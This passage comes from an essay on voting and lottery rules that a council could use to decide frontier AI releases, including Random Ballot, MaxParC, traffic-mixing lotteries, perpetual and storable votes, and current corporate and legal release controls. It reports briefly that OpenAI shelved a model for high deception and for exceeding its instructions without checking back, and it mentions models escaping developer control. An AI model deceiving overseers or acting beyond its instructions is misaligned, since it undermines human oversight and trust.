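| Random Ballot | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| Anyone can veto | 0.01% | 58% |

Random Ballot lifts the unilateralist's curse, in that it favours neither action nor inaction. Bostrom and colleagues say the same of a rule that lets the tallest person decide, but they note that nothing corrects that person's errors. A majority vote in effect follows the median estimate, so extreme errors do not matter. With 100 voters, a majority would almost never be wrong under these assumptions, but Random Ballot would still be wrong 16% of the time.

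A lottery does spare its voters some difficult reasoning. People who can act alone should consider why nobody else has acted, and should act only if their estimate is more than barely positive. In a version of the model where the true value is also random, the best threshold is about half a standard deviation above zero for two people and one standard deviation above zero for four. Under Random Ballot, a voter whose ballot is drawn learns nothing about what the others think, so voters can follow their own estimates.

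MaxParC lets members who share a goal pool their judgements, but doing so is risky. In a yes-or-no vote on a harmful release, about 84 of 100 members would judge it correctly. If everybody rates both options above zero, the option with the higher average rating wins, so the 84 prevail. But if the 16 who wrongly favour the release rate "no release" at 0, while the other 84 rate the release at 1 as a gesture of openness, all 100 members approve the release and only 84 approve "no release". The release then wins for certain. Anyone who thinks a release is dangerous should therefore rate it at 0, which brings back the 16% chance that the release goes ahead.

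The model applies when people disagree about facts, but the council's three factions want different things, and pooling their views would not reveal which of them is right. In practice, a dispute over a frontier system would involve disagreements about both facts and goals. A lottery is easier to defend for dividing power between interests than for settling whether a system is dangerous.

Lone dissenters have also done much good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle that people should hold back. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have opposed it. They suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have kept unilateral action rare in the past. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, builds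 on their concession. A small chance for dissenters may be worth keeping where a mistake would do little harm. Ellsberg's example is weaker support for giving one voter in a hundred a 1% chance of an irreversible release, because the possible harm is so much larger.

The size of a reckless minority also depends on who votes. Bostrom and colleagues warn that a vote among only those able to take a step may be skewed, because people who thought the step a bad idea may never have developed the ability to take it. A council of only AI developers would have this problem, and under a proportional rule the skew would directly raise the chance of release.

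### Who screens the menu?

Heitzig and colleagues rely on the ban on options that violate basic rights to exclude extreme proposals. They want the same safeguard under majority rule, since majorities have often voted to curtail minorities' rights. A council on AI could add safety limits. Failing a single critical check is often enough to block a high-stakes deployment already, according to *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026).

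Screening can stop a lone member who insists on R, because an excluded option has no chance of winning. But a screener who rejects R, L, Y and Z chooses N before anyone votes, and F1's 55% share of the power then has no effect. If the screener admits every option, R could still win because of that lone member.

The screener can shift power between factions even by removing an option that has no chance of winning. Suppose Z is not available, so F1 and F2 agree on Y. Y then has an 80% chance of winning, N has 20%, and R has none. If the screener removes R, Y becomes F1's favourite, and F1 will support it whatever F2 does. F2 can then go back to voting for L. The chances become 55% for Y, 25% for L and 20% for N, which raises F2's expected value from 0.72 to 0.745 and cuts F1's from 0.72 to 0.495.

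Adding more screeners doesn't necessarily help. If five bodies must each clear an option, at least one would block a beneficial release 58% of the time under the assumptions of the earlier table. The council also has to decide who appoints the screener, and a simple majority vote would again let F1 control which options are eligible.

The council could limit the screener's discretion by setting the safety limits before it knows which system they will apply to, and by requiring written reasons for each rejection. Someone would still have to judge whether a test result exceeds a limit. With screening, the procedure is therefore a veto on safety grounds followed by a lottery among the remaining options. This combination may be sensible, but it protects a cautious minority only if the screener shares the minority's view of the danger.

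### Would the threat of a draw prevent draws?

If factions fear the draw enough to agree on a compromise, the council may seldom need to hold the draw. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) applies a similar arrangement to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how plausible the person finds it. The delegates decide by what amounts to Random Ballot, but they negotiate first, and can propose new options, agree on a compromise, or trade votes on one motion for votes on another. A council that meets to decide on a single release cannot trade votes in this way, because it has no other motions.

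The threat of a draw works only if the factions treat the result as final, and MaxParC's equilibrium results also require a compromise that everyone, or a large enough alliance, prefers to the draw. In the simulations, about four in five decisions still ended in a draw. That is harmless when a group is choosing lunch, but even one draw in five might be too many for a series of irreversible releases.

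The threat of a draw also puts the most pressure on those who have the most to fear from it. Suppose 80 members want a release, which they value at 1, and 20 oppose it. If they fail to agree on monitoring, the draw gives the release an 80% chance, which is worth 0.8 to the 80. The other 20 value no release at 1 and the release at −10, so the draw is worth 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 1 = −7.8 to them. Everyone would prefer a lightly monitored release that the 80 value at 0.9 and the 20 at −5. The 20 may therefore accept terms they consider terrible, while the 80 lose only 0.1 if the talks collapse. With a veto, the 20 would have the stronger bargaining position.

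### Sharing traffic between models

Heitzig and colleagues suggest using their rules for more consequential matters when the thing at stake can be divided. For example, a parliament's seats could go to parties in proportion to the winning chances MaxParC would give them, so no draw would be needed.

Choo and colleagues apply this idea to AI deployment, though without proportional power. A provider can run several models at once, for example by sending 90% of its traffic to a capable but risky model and 10% to a safer one. This mixture may satisfy stakeholders who would reject each model on its own. Choo and colleagues call the mixture a lottery, but the provider draws again for each request. Over millions of requests, the actual shares would almost exactly match the planned ones, so the objection that a single draw leaves everything to luck doesn't apply.

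Each stakeholder values every option between 0 and 1 and has a minimum standard. A stakeholder accepts a mixture if its average value, weighted by the options' shares, meets that standard. The search is for a mixture that everybody accepts. In one of their examples, three stakeholders consider three options, here called A, B and C:

| Stakeholder | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Minimum | Value of 25% A, 60% B, 15% C |
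|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.640 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.320 |

No single option satisfies everyone. Stakeholders 2 and 3 reject A, stakeholder 3 rejects B, and stakeholders 1 and 2 reject C. The mixture in the last column meets all three stakeholders' standards. For example, it is worth 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.60 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.64 to stakeholder 1.

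In practice, nobody knows these numbers, and stakeholders may be unable to state them. The algorithm therefore uses only their answers about whether they would accept a given mixture. Each stakeholder first says whether they would accept each option alone. The algorithm then mixes an option they reject with one they accept, and narrows down the share at which their answer changes. For example, stakeholder 3 accepts a mixture of B and C once C's share reaches 12.5%. With *m* options, at most *m* − 1 such turning points are needed to describe every mixture a stakeholder would accept.

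The algorithm saves questions by learning a person's limits only when that person objects. The example shows how:

1. It proposes 100% A. Stakeholder 1 accepts and stakeholder 2 refuses, so it learns stakeholder 2's limits.
2. It proposes the mixture with the most A that stakeholder 2 would accept, which is 37.5% A and 62.5% B. Stakeholder 1 accepts and stakeholder 3 refuses, so it learns stakeholder 3's limits.
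3. It proposes about 29.7% A, 57.8% B and 12.5% C. Stakeholder 1 accepts, and the search ends.

Stakeholder 1 has answered only three questions. The final mixture differs from the one in the table because several mixtures satisfy everyone.

If no mixture would satisfy everyone, the algorithm proves it. The simplest case has two options and two stakeholders, each of whom insists on at least a 60% chance for a different option. A conflict among any number of stakeholders can be demonstrated with at most *m* of them, so the council could see whose demands are incompatible. Choo and colleagues conclude that the menu of options then has to change, for instance through added safeguards, because further searching cannot find an acceptable mixture. Finding the mixture that satisfies the most stakeholders, as a fallback, is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

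The number of questions grows at most in proportion to

*n*² + *n* · *m* · log(1/*ε*),

where *n* is the number of stakeholders and *ε* is the smallest step on the scale of values. The logarithm means that a scale ten times finer adds only a fixed number of questions per turning point. A randomised version avoids most of the *n*² term and, when stakeholders greatly outnumber options, learns the limits of only a small fraction of them on average. It is just as reliable, since chance affects only how many questions it asks. A good guess about who will be hardest to satisfy also saves questions. But every method that is always correct needs a number of questions that grows at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders. With a few hundred organisations that would be feasible, but with the general public it would not.

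This procedure gives every stakeholder a veto, and Choo and colleagues deliberately leave strategic answers aside. The outcome therefore depends on the standard of comparison. They mention that stakeholders may compare a proposal with whatever would otherwise be in use. If that is the status quo, F3 will accept only N. If the council could instead require members to accept anything at least as good as the benchmark lottery, the minimums would be 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20. If R, L and N were the only options, the only mixture that would pass would be 55% R, 25% L and 20% N.

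### What a share cannot limit

A practical limit of the method is that nobody can carry out that mixture by routing traffic, because R, L and N differ in who has access to the system, not in which model answers a request. Sharing fails entirely for published weights, because people keep their copies and no provider can send part of their traffic elsewhere.

Even with hosted models, a small share of traffic may carry a large part of the risk. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, and the risky model causes one severe accident per billion requests. If it handles all the traffic, the chance of at least one accident within a year is about 97%. Cutting its share to 10% still leaves a chance of about 31%, almost a third of the original. Choo and colleagues assume that a stakeholder's valuation changes in proportion to the shares. That assumption fits the expected number of accidents,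 but not the chance of having at least one, which is the relevant measure when only the first accident matters.

Random routing is less effective against deliberate misuse. If the service sends each request to the risky model with a 10% probability, someone who repeats a request 22 times has a 90% chance of reaching it at least once. The provider could assign each user permanently to one model, but an attacker might open more accounts. Thieves who copy the risky model also gain as much whether it handles 10% of the traffic or all of it.

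A better design might send dangerous requests to the safer model instead of dividing all requests at random. This would be a new option, like Y or Z, rather than a mixture of existing ones, and stakeholders could vote on it directly.

### Taking turns without chance

A council that makes many decisions can avoid lotteries by using perpetual voting, the subject of Lackner and Maly's *Perpetual Voting* (2021). *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) describes one family of perpetual voting rules, in which each voter's weight depends on how often they have lost, and the option with the greatest total weight wins.

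Suppose the council votes on one system after another, and 80 members always want a release while 20 never do. Each voter's weight is 1 plus the number of votes they have lost, and ties go to release. The 20 lose the first four votes while their combined weight rises from 20 to 80. In the fifth vote it reaches 100, and they win. The 80 have now lost once, so their combined weight doubles to 160. The 20 win again in the tenth vote, which gives them exactly two decisions in ten.

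Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, extend this to groups that are not defined in advance and may agree only some of the time. If a share *α* of the voters agrees in a share *β* of the rounds, the group should be satisfied in a share *α* × *β* of all rounds, rounded down to a whole number. They show that a rule known as Sequential Phragmén meets this standard while deciding one round at a time, if a decision counts as satisfying the group whenever any member approves it. This is a weak standard, because the members may take turns being satisfied. To meet stronger versions, one rule needs the number of rounds in advance, and another needs everyone's preferences for all rounds in advance. A council on AI can't know what systems it will consider next year or what its members will think of them.

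Perpetual voting also assumes that the same people vote each time. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes artificial stand-ins for absent voters. A council whose membership changed every few months would have to decide whether new members inherit their predecessors' losses.

The greatest difficulty for AI releases is that every round counts the same. In the example, the 20 members block the fifth and tenth systems, whether or not these are the dangerous ones. If they most feared the third system and its weights are already public, later wins are poor compensation. The majority could also schedule a minor but contested update for the fifth vote so that the minority uses up its turn on it. Chandak and colleagues describe a series of independent decisions, but admit that in many applications the issues are not completely separable.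 Successive AI releases surely aren't separable, because blocking one system achieves little if a similar one is already out. AIhub's *Proportional aggregation of preferences for sequential decision making* (2024) acknowledges that going with the majority might be best for a single decision.

**Storable votes** let a minority choose its moment. Each voter has one regular vote on every proposal and a stock of bonus votes to spend at any time. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, give an example with 55 people who want to pass three proposals and 45 who want to stop them:

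| Proposal | Worth to each of the 55 if it passes | Worth to each of the 45 if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

Under majority rule, all three proposals pass, for a total of 330 points. If the third failed, the total would be 410. That could happen if each voter had two bonus votes. The 45 could use all of theirs against the third proposal, casting 135 votes in total, while the 55 saved theirs for the first. In laboratory experiments, minorities won about as often as the theory predicted.

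Tests with real political issues are also encouraging. Casella and Sanchez (2018), in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, asked Californians about four proposed ballot initiatives and found that storable votes made minority victories possible and produced higher welfare than majority voting. Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, estimated that with a single bonus vote, a minority with particularly intense preferences would have a 15–30% chance of winning at least one contest.

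Storable votes don't guarantee a minority a win on any particular issue. In the example, the 55 could cast 165 votes on the third proposal and defeat the 45 if they cared enough. F3 would be in a weaker position in the council. Its 20 members would need four bonus votes each to outvote the other 80 members' regular votes, 100 to 80, and block a release. If those 80 also had four bonus votes each, they could win by using just 21 of their 320 bonus votes. They would surely do so for a release that mattered to them, so storable votes would protect F3 mainly on the decisions its opponents cared least about.

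## Who decides on AI releases today, and what would such a rule need?

Developers mostly decide whether to release their AI systems. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

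The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out who decides on the company's AI releases. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

OpenAI also applies and revises these rules itself. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means that it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model, but OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

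Other developers have similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready, along with plans for internal and external oversight. Some companies have also changed who chooses their directors. In 2023 Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust to elect part of its board. Such a trust can influence releases through the directors it elects, but it doesn't vote on the releases themselves.

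### What governments can stop

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the Act, but the company's older framework may define catastrophic risk differently. A release may therefore have to pass two risk tests, one based on the Act and the company's own.

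In the United States, a dispute broke out in October 2026 over how hard it should be to block a release. Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

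According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the court would decide "without deference" to the department or independent evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model unblocked.

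In the council of 100, the default is no release, but under this draft a release would go ahead unless the department and the court both agreed to stop it. Suppose each recognises a harmful release 84% of the time, as individual judges did in the earlier table based on Bostrom and colleagues' model. If their errors were independent, they would both vote to block it 71% of the time, so 29% of harmful releases would get through. They would wrongly block a beneficial release less than 3% of the time. The real figures would depend on how the court interpreted "imminent", and a narrow reading could let far more harmful releases through.

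The main rival to Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Both bills require outside evaluators to assess models, but the draft would let evaluators certify themselves and sets no standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on security and on models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording that would override state laws.

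The US government's existing powers are less clear. Third Way treats a federal veto over releases as already in place. If it is, the draft would narrow that power. Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a model than it is under existing law.

### Outsiders can advise

No outside group of stakeholders appears to have a binding vote on any frontier release, and no body appears to decide releases by lottery. Companies have consulted the public on other matters. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, describe citizens' assemblies at Meta and an exercise in which Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude. They point out that the companies still choose the questions and decide whether a recommendation is feasible.

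More recent plans don't include a vote either. In December 2025, OpenAI announced its Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group of security specialists, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses "democratic governance" to mean common rules on transparency and accountability, with public institutions that test models before release. Elected governments would write such rules, so the term has some meaning, but a minority that lost the election would have no say in the decision.

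### Research on social choice for AI

Researchers have thought more about voting on how a model behaves than about voting on whether to release it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, including Heitzig, 2024) is the usual starting point. This position paper, which grew out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley, concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. People disagree about which answers are better, so a developer who pools their judgements is using a voting rule, even if nobody deliberately chose one.

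The choice of rule can determine which option wins. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, where the Borda count elects C, instant-runoff voting elects A, and Ranked Pairs elects B. They also discuss rules that output probabilities. A model that varies its answers to a controversial question can represent several views, including considerations from the side that a fixed answer would leave out.

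Bachmann and colleagues come closer to addressing release decisions. The first decision in their framework is whether anyone should develop and deploy an AI system for a given purpose. They want stakeholders to consider harm to third parties when making this decision, and to be free to conclude that the best solution involves no technology. But they deliberately propose no voting rule or institution for making it.

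A team led by Markus Brill, which includes Heitzig, plans to combine people's safety requirements for a "gatekeeper AI", a system that would limit the risks from other AI agents. The team wants to ask stakeholders which risk thresholds and safety conditions they would accept. Dong and colleagues' rules for collective consent address a similar question. A council could use such thresholds to screen its menu but would still need a way to choose among the options that passed.

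Conitzer, Heitzig and Wesley Holliday organised another workshop in Paris in February 2026. The sample topics in *Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety 2026 Europe* include software for collective choice, collective feedback for training and the steering of AI systems, but not release decisions. However, the organisers invited work on any aspect of AI that might benefit from collective decisions.

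### A lottery that follows the majority

Some of this research uses chance without giving minorities any protection. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, propose training models to imitate **maximal lotteries**, the rule that Brandl and colleagues studied because it seldom needs a draw. It works with margins. The margin *m*(*x*, *y*) is the number of voters who prefer *x* to *y* minus the number who prefer *y* to *x*. A lottery *p* is maximal if, for every other lottery *q*,

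Σ *p*(*x*) · *q*(*y*) · *m*(*x*, *y*) ≥ 0, summed over all pairs of options.

If someone draws one option from *p* and another from *q*, then on average at least as many people support the option from *p* as the one from *q*.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example in which five people choose a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. The Borda count gives red 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although three of the five prefer blue. The researchers consider red's win a defect, and they cite a proof that standard RLHF in effect uses the Borda count. A maximal lottery would select blue for certain, while Random Ballot would give red a 40% chance.

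The same goes for the council of 100, where R beats every rival head to head and F2 and F3 would get nothing.

The rule does choose by lottery when majority preferences form a cycle, but even then the odds may not match the sizes of the groups. In Conitzer and colleagues' example, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. Each option's chance in the maximal lottery is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the odds for A, B and C are 3 to 7 to 1.

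| Option | First choices | Random Ballot | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 35% | 27% |
| B | 9 | 39% | 64% |
| C | 6 | 26% | 9% |

A quarter of the voters support C, but it has less than a one in ten chance of being chosen. This suits a developer who wants a model to reflect majority opinion on each question. A council that wanted to protect its minorities would have to check separately whether the rule gives them proportional power.

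### Random dictators for model behaviour

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) applies a rule with proportional power to the behaviour of AI models. The rule is random dictatorship, the weighted form of Random Ballot. In the paper's setup, a system repeatedly chooses between two answers, and each person's utility is a weighted sum of the answer's features. A random dictatorship draws one person and answers as that person would.

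No one can gain by lying, because a person's report matters only if the draw selects that person, and the weights don't depend on the reports. The developer also needs only one model, rather than one for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give everyone the same expected welfare as the draw, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, because its answers already vary at random.

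Other rules are also strategyproof in this model, including a majority vote on each question, so giving voters no incentive to lie doesn't show that a rule protects minorities. Gibbard's theorem left only random dictatorships because it allowed for every possible set of preferences, while the preferences in this model have a simpler structure.

Proportional power also doesn't prevent serious harm to a few people. Suppose 99 people prefer one answer by 1 point each, but it would leave the hundredth person 1,000 points worse off. The other answer is better by 901 points in total, but a random dictatorship with equal weights gives the harmful answer 99% of the time. The paper proves that the rule can fall short of the best possible total by any factor. With real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the rule lost only a limited part of the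 best total. But some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers were still worse off than with a model that chose at random.

A developer could instead maximise total welfare while guaranteeing each person a minimum. Mathematically, this means giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. Average welfare drops as the minimum rises, and in the chatbot data a small number of people accounted for the drop. Such a guarantee is more like a veto on severe harm than a share of the power.

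The two papers also describe RLHF differently. Maura-Rivero and colleagues assume that the trained model nearly always gives the answer with the highest score, which makes RLHF equivalent to Borda. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model gives each answer with a probability that matches the training data. Under that assumption, RLHF has the same effect on welfare as asking a randomly chosen rater each time. If raters are consistent and each has the same influence on every question, this is a random dictatorship whose weights the developer set by recruiting the raters.

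A model can reflect each group in proportion to its weight across many answers, but a release council makes a single decision from a single draw. This research includes no design for such a council, so anyone setting one up would have to work out the details from how the rules operate.

### Who has a seat, and how much does it count?

Conitzer and colleagues list several ways to choose representatives when a developer can't ask everyone affected. The developer could select a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, let stakeholders elect representatives under a proportional rule, or let them delegate their votes to people they trust. Someone would have to speak for small children and animals. Bachmann and colleagues would also accept advocacy groups and regulators as representatives, since few members of the public are experts on machine learning.

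A randomly selected panel works well with a lottery rule. If 20% of the public opposes a release, a random panel of 100 people will usually contain between 12 and 28 opponents. Under Random Ballot, the overall chance of no release is still 20%, because drawing a panel and then a ballot from it gives every member of the public the same chance of deciding. Under majority rule, an unrepresentative panel could reverse a close result.

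Most councils would probably mix different kinds of members, and the weights of these groups then determine how much power each opinion has. Suppose the council has four groups of members and votes between release and no release (N). If group *g* has weight *w*(*g*) and a share *s*(*g*) of its members back N, the guaranteed chance of N is

Σ *w*(*g*) · *s*(*g*), summed over all groups.

The table shows the result for three sets of weights, with everybody's opinion staying the same.

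| Group | Share backing N | Equal weights | More weight for developers | More weight for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0% | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Governments | 20% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Civil society organisations | 40% | 25% | 20% | 30% |
| Public panel | 60% | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| **Chance of N** | | **30%** | **20%** | **40%** |
| **Chance of N if each group votes as a bloc** | | **25%** | **10%** | **40%** |

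Whoever sets the weights can double the chance of N without changing anyone's mind. Under majority rule, N would lose in all three cases as long as members voted individually, so nobody would have much reason to argue over a few percentage points of weight. Under a proportional rule, moving one point of weight from developers to the public panel adds 0.6 points to the chance of N, so a council with a lottery rule should expect a longer fight over seats than one with majority rule.

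In the last row, each group must cast all its votes the way its majority prefers. Opponents of release among the governments and civil society organisations then lose their influence because they are outvoted within their own groups. To make power proportional, a council has to let members of the same group vote differently.

Weights also affect the conditions that voters set under MaxParC, since the rule would add up voters' weights instead of counting each voter equally. If a government with 10% of the weight refuses a compromise, the compromise can keep the other members' support only if they rate it above 10. But ratings that high also let smaller members with a combined weight of 10% free-ride.

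Bachmann and colleagues want stakeholders to set the weights democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers, and to adjust them for different decisions. But somebody must choose the council's members, so the question of who decides remains. The weights should at least be final before anyone votes. If a group could get more weight by claiming that a release would affect it badly, it would have a reason to exaggerate.

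### Who writes the menu?

Under a proportional rule, whoever writes the menu can still strongly influence the result. Suppose the developer shares F1's preferences and offers only R (general release) and Y (staged release with monitoring). F2 and F3 both rank Y above R, so R gets a 55% chance and Y gets 45%. This lottery is worth 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.955 to F1, compared with 0.80 on the full menu, where Z wins. It is worth about 0.41 to F2 and nothing to F3.

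The danger is realistic. Cohen and Suzor cite interviews with AI practitioners which suggest that commercial laboratories tend to consult the public quickly on narrow questions and seldom let it help set the agenda.

A regulator could write the menu instead, or the council could admit any option that a few members propose. Either way, whoever writes the options would need information that only the developer has. Z requires an outside audit and a way to withdraw the system, and the developer could say that neither is possible. To check such claims, the council would need its own evaluators with access to the model. Cohen and Suzor's conditions for effective public challenges to a company's decisions include access to independent information, the ability to organise and a separation of powers. Under a separation of powers, the developer shouldn't both propose the options and rule on which ones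 are feasible.

### A draw that anyone can check

The losers of a draw will want proof that nobody rigged it. The council could draw numbered balls in front of witnesses. It could also announce in advance that it will derive the winning ballot from the results of a public event that nobody involved controls, such as next Saturday's national lottery. It would have to publish the numbered list of ballots before the draw, so that no official could rearrange the list after seeing the result.

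The factions could also produce the random number together. The council numbers its 100 ballots from 0 to 99, and each faction seals a number from the same range in an envelope. An official opens the envelopes, adds the numbers and keeps the last two digits. If the factions wrote 37, 88 and 61, the sum is 186 and ballot 86 decides. As long as one faction picks its number at random and keeps it secret, every ballot has the same chance whatever the others write, so a faction that does this doesn't need to trust the others.

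This method fails if a faction can withdraw its envelope. Suppose F3 is due to open its envelope last, sees that it would lose and withdraws it, so the council starts again. F3 then gets a second chance whenever it loses, which raises the chance of N from 20% to 1 − 0.8² = 36%. A notary who holds all the envelopes and opens them together would prevent this.

Checking the count is harder than checking the draw. Under MaxParC, anyone could repeat the count if the council published every ballot without names, but this would make votes easier to buy. With five options and 101 ratings for each, there are about 10.5 billion possible ballots, so a buyer could ask for an unusual combination, such as 37 for L and 3 for R, and look for it in the published list. The council could publish only which options each ballot ended up approving, which leaves 32 patterns, but then outsiders couldn't check whether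 the approvals followed from the ratings. If the members are organisations that answer to their own supporters, open voting may be simpler.

### Is the developer bound by the result?

A developer could promise to follow the council's decisions but later change its mind, just as it can revise its own safety policies. A contract would be stronger if the penalty for breaking it exceeded what the developer could earn by doing so. The strongest option is a law that requires the council's approval before release. In the United States, Anthropic's draft bill would probably rule that out, because it would allow only a court to stop a model, at the Commerce Department's request.

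If the developer can ignore the result, voters have less reason to compromise. If the factions fall back on the benchmark lottery and everyone knows that the developer will go ahead with R even if the draw selects N, R's chance is 75%. F1 would still prefer Z, which is worth 0.80 to it, but F3 could no longer threaten anyone with a draw and would have to accept almost any terms. If the developer also ignored a draw for L, R would be certain and F1 would have no reason to accept Z.

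The opposite case also needs a rule, since a council can hardly force a company to publish a model that the company considers unsafe. If OpenAI had submitted GPT-6.1 Astra to a council and the council had voted for release, OpenAI's own tests would still have been a good reason to hold it back. A vote for release should therefore permit release but not require it. This gives the developer a veto in favour of N, which it could abuse by refusing any release with conditions attached. To limit that, the council could require the developer to say before the vote which options it would carry out, and put only those to the vote. The developer would then have to reveal its objections before it knew the result, although it could still exclude Z by objecting to the audit.

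### Evidence that arrives after the vote

OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch, so a council should expect some important evidence to arrive late. After approving a release of weights, the council could require a waiting period before publication so that outside evaluators can test the final version.

For hosted systems, the council could let a minority call a short pause that ends automatically. Suppose 20 members can suspend a system once, for one of the 24 months in which the decision matters. If Z has won, F3 could misuse this power to get a month of N, but its average value would rise only from 0.80 to 0.81, while those of F1 and F2 would fall to 0.77. F3 would therefore have little reason to call a pause without good cause, and a month might be long enough to examine a serious warning.

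The rule would also need a way to get warnings to the council. Anthropic's draft bill would require evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Stanciuc notes that the developer could pay the evaluators under the bill, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. A council could adopt the same deadline but pay the evaluators itself, so that they wouldn't depend on the developer for their next contract.

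If the evidence justifies a new vote, the council has to prevent the losers of the first draw from using the new vote as a second chance. Keeping one sealed random number for each system would do this for a yes-or-no vote. When there are more than two options, the council could keep the number of the winning ballot and let members revise their ratings. If the evidence changed nobody's mind, the result would stay the same. But once the first result is public, the member whose ballot won may know that it will decide again, and everyone else will know whom to lobby.
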